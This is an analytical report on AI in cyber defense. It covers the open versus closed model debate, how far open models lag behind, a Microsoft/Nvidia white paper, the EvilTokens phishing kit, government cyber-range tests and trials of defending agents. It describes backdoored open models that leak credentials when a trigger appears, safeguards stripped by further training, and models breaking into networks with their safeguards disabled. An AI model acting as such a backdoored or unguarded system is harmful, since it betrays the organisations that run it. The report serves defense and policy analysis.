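Supporters of open models see them as more than an emergency backup. The Linux Foundation argues that people who depend on AI should be able to understand and secure the systems they run, and that closed models from a few companies can't make this possible alone. After the intrusion, Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

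NVIDIA lists inspection and adaptation among the main advantages of open models. Inspection is useful mostly because a company can test the exact version it will run, as often as it likes, without a provider changing the model or blocking the tests. Nobody can read a model's weights like source code, because they are billions of numbers that don't show how the model will respond to a particular email.

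A stronger argument for open models is that defenders can adapt them. CrowdStrike's small triage model became much more accurate after the company trained it on its own alerts. Some providers of closed models also let customers train them further, but the provider decides which models and methods are available, and it receives the training data. For a security company, that data includes details of its customers' break-ins.

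Privacy is probably the best reason for an ordinary company to run its own model. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, notes that open-weight models can run entirely on infrastructure the company controls, while hosted services require sending prompts and data to someone else. A hospital investigating a theft of patient records might have to spend days asking lawyers whether it may upload the records, whereas with a local model it can start immediately.

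Supporters also want to avoid depending on one supplier. A downloaded model still works if its developer raises prices, changes its rules or goes out of business, but new versions may stop coming. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, and OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* mentions reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most capable systems. A company that relied on Chinese models could keep its old copy but might fall behind.

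Nvidia says the strongest strategy is often to use open models for control and specialized work, and closed models for the hardest general tasks.

### The case against publishing weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how dangerous AI models are, acknowledges the benefits of open weights but warns that they let harmful abilities spread quickly and irreversibly. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but anyone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards by training it further, which AISI says is quick and cheap.

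Some open models have few safeguards to remove. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same lack of refusals helped Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 will help both investigators and attackers, and it is no better than the closed services at telling them apart.

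Developers also can't take back published weights if criminals start using them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints.

Criminals do appear to use these models. In November the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, warned that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency largely blamed widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on a provider's servers. The NCSC's finding supports the concern about open models, but it also shows that criminals can get access to models whose weights are private. The report doesn't give the number of attacks that used open models or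 the number that used resellers.

The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary security practices would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, a company will gain more from closing forgotten accounts and installing patches than from choosing the right kind of model.

Some people sympathetic to open models have had doubts. After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialize.

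A security team and a government face different decisions about open models. GLM-5.2 is already public, so a company that refuses on principle to use it gives up a useful tool without taking anything away from attackers. That doesn't justify publishing every stronger model, because the next one might help attackers more than defenders, and nobody could undo its release.

### How far open models lag behind

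The cost of relying on open models depends on how far they are behind. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases the estimate on GLM-5.3, which had the best score of any open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. The two estimates overlap and use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. A Microsoft community post summarizes a threat report that put the gap at about seven months for orchestrating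 attacks.

The gap in general ability seems to be smaller. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A company that can't use Chinese models may therefore have to accept a longer delay, though these figures aren't specific to security.

Several months can matter a great deal in finding new flaws. Suppose the best closed model can find a certain flaw today, open models will be able to find it in six and a half months, and the software's maker needs two months to fix it and get users to update. If the maker scans with the closed model now, users will be safe four and a half months before an attacker with an open model could find the flaw. If the maker has only open models, it can't find the flaw before the attacker can, and users may be exposed for two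 months.

Attackers who buy stolen access to closed models would shorten that lead, and two equally good models won't always find the same flaws. But the example shows why restricting the strongest models can help defenders, even if the restriction works only for a while, and why a company looking for flaws in its own software should want a closed model. For investigating a break-in, a model that is behind the strongest ones may be enough, as it seems to have been for Hugging Face.

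Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open models were advancing too fast for limits on Mythos to matter. That goes too far if defenders use the delay these limits create well, but so far they often haven't. Badhwar's figure for open source software implies that most recently found flaws still had no patch, and a flaw that stays unpatched for a year will outlast any head start the limits give defenders.

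A patch can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Open source developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to do this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An open model can be dangerous without matching the best closed ones if it can use the fix to locate the flaw. Developers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

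### Where the companies stand

In late July, days before the alliance launched, 25 companies and organizations signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery. The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day. *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026) described a rift in the industry over how to develop and govern AI.

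The letter was about government policy, while the alliance is about sharing security tools. Signing one didn't mean joining the other.

| Company | July letter | Nvidia's alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Among the first signatories | Founder |
| Microsoft | Among the first signatories | Founding member |
| OpenAI | Signed within about a day | Not a member on 2 September |
| Google | Signed within about a day | Not a founding member |
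| Anthropic | Did not sign | Not a member on 2 September |

Anthropic did not sign the letter, but it opposes blanket bans on open models, as does Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Many policies fall between a ban on all open models and no restrictions, such as requiring developers to test the most capable models before they publish the weights.

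OpenAI signed the letter but offers defenders its strongest cyber abilities through vetted access. Microsoft also signed the letter and joined the alliance, yet limits its security model to approved customers. Both companies can consistently defend other people's right to publish weights while keeping their own private. But Microsoft's support for open models is weak evidence that it considers them safe for cyber work, since it chose not to publish its security model's weights.

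Nvidia has gone furthest in promoting open models, and its campaign seems to have affected policy. Tech Policy Press reports that the US government's voluntary safety review of new AI models apparently excludes open-weight ones, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. If any models should be reviewed before release, there is a strong case for including open ones, because their developers can't withdraw them afterward.

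### The Microsoft and Nvidia white paper

In October Microsoft and Nvidia published a joint white paper for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced it on Microsoft's security blog. The white paper sorts the risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias, and divides these into 30 narrower types.

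According to the paper, openness alone doesn't determine how risky a system is. Open and closed models share many risks, and the main difference is who has to control them. The provider of a closed model often supplies filters and monitoring with it. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) explains that an open model often arrives as bare files, so the company has to add these protections itself. Cooley warns that companies running open models may also lack the contractual protection that providers offer against claims over harmful or inaccurate output.

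Tampering is a particular danger with open models because several people may have trained a model further, merged it with another or compressed it before a company downloads it. These changes can weaken the model's safeguards without reducing its performance, so it may still do well on the company's tests.

Someone may also have added a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery built one into a small open model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model in OpenAI's coding tool, it worked as a coding assistant until the trigger appeared, then leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by making small changes to a model's built-in memory.

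Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because even a million test questions won't expose it unless one contains the trigger. This is especially worrying for a model that reads security logs, since an intruder can add text to the logs, and that text could include the trigger.

Microsoft and Nvidia therefore tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a cryptographic signature to check that the file is the one its developer published before testing what the model does. If a model has no signature, the company should record this as an unresolved risk. The advice is sound, but as with signed skills, the file will still pass the signature check if the original developer planted the backdoor.

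A company can limit this danger by restricting what the model can reach. If it follows Hugging Face's advice and prepares an open model for investigating break-ins, it could download the model from the developer, check the signature and keep a copy on machines with no outside connection. It could then give the model read-only access to copies of the logs, with passwords and keys removed where possible. Even a backdoored model would have no way to send the logs to anyone or change the company's systems. It could still misrepresent the evidence, so staff should check its main findings against the original records.

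The team should also practice using the model on logs from an old incident, and repeat the exercise when it replaces the model. Otherwise, it may discover during an attack that the model is too slow, or that the only person who knows how to start it is away.

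## Whether defense is keeping pace with AI-assisted attacks

Some attacks now run at machine speed, and Microsoft cites that speed in selling Perception as a defense that is just as fast. But most of the attacks British officials saw in the autumn of 2026 used old weaknesses, and a company may still take weeks to install a patch even if it triages its alerts in seconds.

### What the 85 minutes measure

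In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI had compressed the "security cycle" from days to minutes. On the web page introducing the report, it wrote that AI was compressing portions of an attack from days to seconds. Both can be true, since an attack that lasts hours may include a step that takes seconds, but a company can't tell from either figure how long it has to respond.

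Microsoft's more concrete example compares a 14-day phishing campaign with a recent 85-minute one. The recent campaign involved a kit called EvilTokens and grew from 10 targets to 3,000.

Criminals could rent the phishing service EvilTokens for $1,500 to start and $500 a month afterward, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). That comes to about $7,000 for the first year. The victim receives an urgent email, for example about an expiring password, and clicks through to a page that requests a sign-in code from Microsoft. Such codes exist for devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs and printers. The victim pastes the code into Microsoft's genuine sign-in page and approves the request, which signs the attacker in. The attacker doesn't need the password, and a second check by phone doesn't stop the attack because the victim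 completes it. An AI assistant then reads the stolen mailbox to identify who in the company can move money.

The two campaigns are hard to compare. EvilTokens appeared in February 2026, so a campaign from late 2025 must have used something else. Microsoft may also have started timing the campaigns at different points. In an earlier account of this kind of phishing, it wrote that 10 to 15 days before sending anything, attackers typically check which email addresses are active. WeLiveSecurity's *EvilTokens* describes the same preparation in attacks that use the kit. If the 14 days include this preparation and the 85 minutes don't, that could account for most of the difference. The 3,000 people were targets, and Microsoft's comparison doesn't establish how many of them approved the request.

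The total damage is better evidence of what automation changed. *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Microsoft counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organizations. That is about 1.2 inboxes per organization, which suggests the kit was most useful for reaching many companies with little effort, rather than for moving quickly through any one of them.

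The two best responses to EvilTokens don't depend on an agent that decides in seconds. A company that doesn't need device-code sign-in can block it, which stops the attack however fast it runs. The other response is to disrupt the service itself, and in September Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced that the company and its partners had done so. *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that police arrested two people and the operation seized dozens of websites.

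### Old weaknesses, found faster

Attacks seem to have increased later than many people expected. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise since September.

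The attackers were using what the British agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are attack harnesses originally built for red teams. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, as Martin reported. Compared with a person, such a framework works faster, searches more exhaustively, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run.

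An AI agent that tries every possible way into a network generates a lot of activity, which makes it easy to detect, at least until someone builds a framework that prioritizes stealth. For now, this favors companies that monitor their systems and have someone available to respond.

The agency's most useful finding for a company deciding how to spend its money is that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all these attacks. The summer's incidents support this. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

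Even preventable attacks can be hard to prevent. A company that properly secures 99.9% of its 5,000 accounts still has five weak ones, and attackers used to need luck or patience to find them. The agency warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". Companies therefore have to apply good practice more thoroughly than before, and Perception's red agents may be good at searching for the last few gaps. The finding also covers only attacks the agency knows about, which probably excludes those that are hardest to detect.

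### A hardened network with nobody watching

The strongest evidence of what AI attackers can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December, it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for testing attacks). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

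The institute's earlier range, which Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, represented a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to find routes the designers didn't know about.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

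The test was easier than a real attack with the public model because the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network. The result therefore doesn't measure how well defending agents or human analysts would do. It does show that strong security settings alone will not keep such a model out.

Five hours is very fast for breaking into a hardened network, but it is long compared with the median of 28 minutes that Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent took to investigate an incident. If the intruder triggered a clear alert in the first hour, people would have time to stop it. But if the attack began at 11 p.m. at a company where nobody looks at alerts until 8 a.m., it would be over before 5 a.m. For many companies, containment that works at night is probably more useful than making daytime investigations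 seconds faster.

The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told companies to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### Tests with attackers and defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an attacking AI agent against undefended networks, then repeated some of the attacks with a defending AI agent working on the same machines. The defender could tighten settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

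One experiment compared three arrangements of defenders on an open source cyber range. The first put a single defender on a machine that the attacker was likely to pass through. The second put a separate defender on every machine. The third gave one defender full administrator rights over the network, so it could change every machine from one place. With the most effective arrangement, the share of targets the attacker captured fell from 100% to zero on networks of six and 30 machines.

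The results on two commercial cyber ranges were more mixed. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker compromised all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an agent did. In a scenario modeled on a company, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%, from 11 to about six. But it did not stop the attack, and an intruder who controls six machines may already have the customer database.

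A smaller model called alias2-mini, which a company can run on its own computers, defended as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the open source range. In the company scenario, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus and removed malware that Opus had left in place. But it never replaced the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the machines it was protecting, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

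These tests are good evidence that a defending agent can change the outcome, which the British test could not show. They are weaker evidence of how much protection a company would get. The open source tests lasted only an hour, and an attacker with more time might have succeeded. Opus 4.6 is now an old model, and newer attackers and defenders may not have improved equally. The researchers include employees of the company that sells the commercial ranges and of Alias Robotics, which presumably makes alias2-mini.

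The scoring also favored the defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the targets or machines that the attacker captured, so a defender that shut down the email server to keep the attacker out would get a perfect score, even though the company would lose its email.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests defending agents in conditions closer to those of a working company, with simulated users, different attack strategies and changes to the network. It also gives the same task to five people with experience in reading logs. This group is too small to settle whether staff or software defends better, especially since its members could use only a dashboard and a simple form. Still, more tests should include both ordinary users and human defenders.

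### Why attackers can automate more freely

David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* makes the same point but adds that defenders can still do much to realise AI's potential.

Chismon gives two reasons, Martin reported in September. The first is that an attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and it can try again if it fails. A defending agent often gets no such signal. If nothing bad happens after it changes a firewall rule, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may not have been one. The second reason is that a failed attack does the attacker almost no harm, while a failed defense can disrupt systems the company needs. Chismon remarked that some board members would see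 little difference between an attack and a botched defense that takes down the company's computers.

The first reason doesn't apply equally to all defensive work. When MDASH makes an input that crashes a program, the crash is as clear a signal as any attacker gets. This may be why, within defense, AI has advanced furthest in finding flaws, and why so many of the year's launches were tools for it. Perception's closed loop is meant to provide a similar signal for fixes by having a red agent check whether the attack route is gone. But that check can't show whether the fix also stopped the warehouse from printing labels, so the second reason still applies.

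Chismon suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk tasks such as summarizing threat intelligence. In September he thought agentic defense was not ready to be relied on. His own agency is building a system called Cyber Shield that would use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, so he has no obvious motive to understate what agentic defense can do.

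This advice is in some tension with the agency's call in December to patch within hours. A company can't patch everything that fast if a person weighs every change, and patching without checking will sooner or later break something. The company could resolve the conflict by patching its few internet-facing systems within hours, with people on hand to reverse the changes, and taking longer over the rest.

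### More than a thousand fixes a month

Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its November 2026 release, compared with fewer than 100 in March, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). The October release had covered even more, so November was not an outlier.

Other software makers have seen the same trend. Epoch AI counted the CVEs of high or critical severity that 21 major organizations published each month. The record was about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the count then reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI notes that some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, and that the counts change as organizations revise their records. The counts also leave out flaws that researchers have found but not disclosed. Anthropic says that Project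 Glasswing alone has identified more than 10,000 severe flaws.

The flaws existed before anyone counted them, and a published CVE often comes with a patch, so these numbers don't measure danger. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* describes the coming patches as addressing decades of technical debt, meaning old problems that developers put off. Installing the patches will make users safer, but it is slow.

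A software flaw goes through several stages before it is repaired. Someone finds it and proves that it is real. The maker writes a fix, reviews it and usually holds it for the next scheduled release. Publishing the fix also discloses the flaw. Each customer then has to find the affected machines, test the patch and wait until those machines can restart. The table shows an invented flaw going through these stages before and after the maker starts using AI.

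| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and proving the flaw | 60 | 2 |
| Writing and reviewing the fix | 20 | 10 |
| Waiting for the scheduled release | 15 | 15 |
| Testing by the customer | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting for a time to restart | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 42 |

The whole process is 62% shorter, so attackers have less time to find the flaw themselves before the maker fixes it. But the customer still needs 15 days after the release to apply the patch, and this is the most dangerous period because attackers can study the patch to learn about the flaw. If attackers used to need ten days to turn a patch into a working attack and AI cuts that to one, the customer's exposure grows from five days to 14.

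The number of fixes adds to the delay. Windows fixes are installed together in large updates, but each one could break something. If each fix had a one-in-5,000 chance of disrupting an important program at a particular company, a release with 100 fixes would cause trouble about 2% of the time, and one with 1,000 fixes about 18% of the time. That gives the company good reason to test larger releases for longer, which also leaves it exposed for longer. Being able to reverse a single Windows fix without removing the whole update helps, because one bad fix no longer has to hold up the rest.

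The NCSC has warned that finding more flaws can make an organization less secure if it has no process for ranking and fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The agency says patching known flaws and controlling access matter more for most organizations than looking for unknown flaws. This is a fair criticism of a market that has put finding flaws ahead of fixing them, since a company that already has 400 patches waiting gains little from a tool that finds 50 more flaws.

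### What shielding can cover

A vulnerability shield generally keeps attackers from reaching a flaw in a program, without changing the program itself, until someone can install a patch. It might close a network connection, turn off a feature, or reject messages with the unusual form that triggers the flaw.

For example, MDASH found a memory flaw in Windows code for encrypted connections. A company that uses such connections only between its own offices could accept messages only from those offices' addresses. This change takes minutes and needs no restart. In the invented timeline, making it on the day of the release would cut the exposure from 14 days to almost none.

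But the same rule would lock out any employees who connect from hotels. A shield can also miss a second route to the flaw, and an intruder who already controls a machine in one of the offices could still get through. The company therefore has to test the shield much as it would test a patch, although a shield is usually easier to remove. Temporary shields also tend to become permanent once everyone feels safe, so the company has to track which patches it still needs to install.

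Perception's shielding was still in preview in November, even though it addresses the delay that Perception's finished features don't. Faster triage helps a company notice that an attacker is exploiting an unpatched server, but a working shield might prevent the exploitation.

A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, takes a calmer view of the longer term. It compares the new tools to the automated hacking programs of the 2000s, which caused similar alarm until serious defenders began using them in their own testing. The author expects AI to expose some organizations before they can respond, and defenders to catch up as they adopt the same tools. That is plausible for software makers, who can scan their code before they release it, but less reassuring for a factory that can restart its machines only twice a year.

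### Results in real companies

Results from live use are the best guide to how useful a defending agent is, but the companies selling the agents publish many of those results. Microsoft published the QNET case and the 99% precision figure, and both come from its older attack disruption system rather than Perception. Customers' grades of alerts from its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent are more independent, but Microsoft collected and published those too.

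Hugging Face's account differs from the others because the company was itself the victim of the intrusion. AI helped it a great deal in understanding the attack but less in stopping it early, since the intruder still spread through the company's machines over a weekend.

By early December, Perception had been generally available for less than three weeks, which is too short a time to learn whether it prevents break-ins. Even a case study of one customer that went a full year without a serious breach would be almost worthless as evidence. If 2% of companies suffer a serious breach each year, 98% of companies without the product could report the same result. If the product halved that rate, a study would need roughly 2,300 companies with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft and the larger cyber insurers have enough customers to run such a study.

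A single company can learn more from frequent events. It can turn on an agent at half its offices for three months and compare how long containment takes, how many laptops are wrongly isolated, and how many hours staff spend on each incident. Choosing the offices at random matters because managers tend to volunteer their best-run sites.

### What smaller organizations can afford

For a small company, staff time may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the models. Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent used about $2 worth of model tokens in a median investigation. At that rate, 100 investigations a month would cost about $200. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each result, checking all 100 would cost $1,500. Customers pay Microsoft's price rather than the cost of the tokens, but staff time will probably remain a large part of the total cost.

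A company with 30 employees may have no one who can check an AI agent's requests for approval, which limits the agent's usefulness, particularly at night. It would do better with a service that contains clear attacks automatically, or with an outside security firm whose analysts handle these requests for many customers. It should ask that firm how quickly a person responds at 3 a.m. and who pays if the firm isolates the wrong server.

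Small companies do have one advantage, since they have less to patch and fewer old systems that a patch might break. They can often let laptops and cloud services update automatically, remove remote access they no longer use, and block sign-in methods such as device codes. These measures cost little and would have stopped many of the attacks that the NCSC described. A small company should take them before it pays for agents by the unit.
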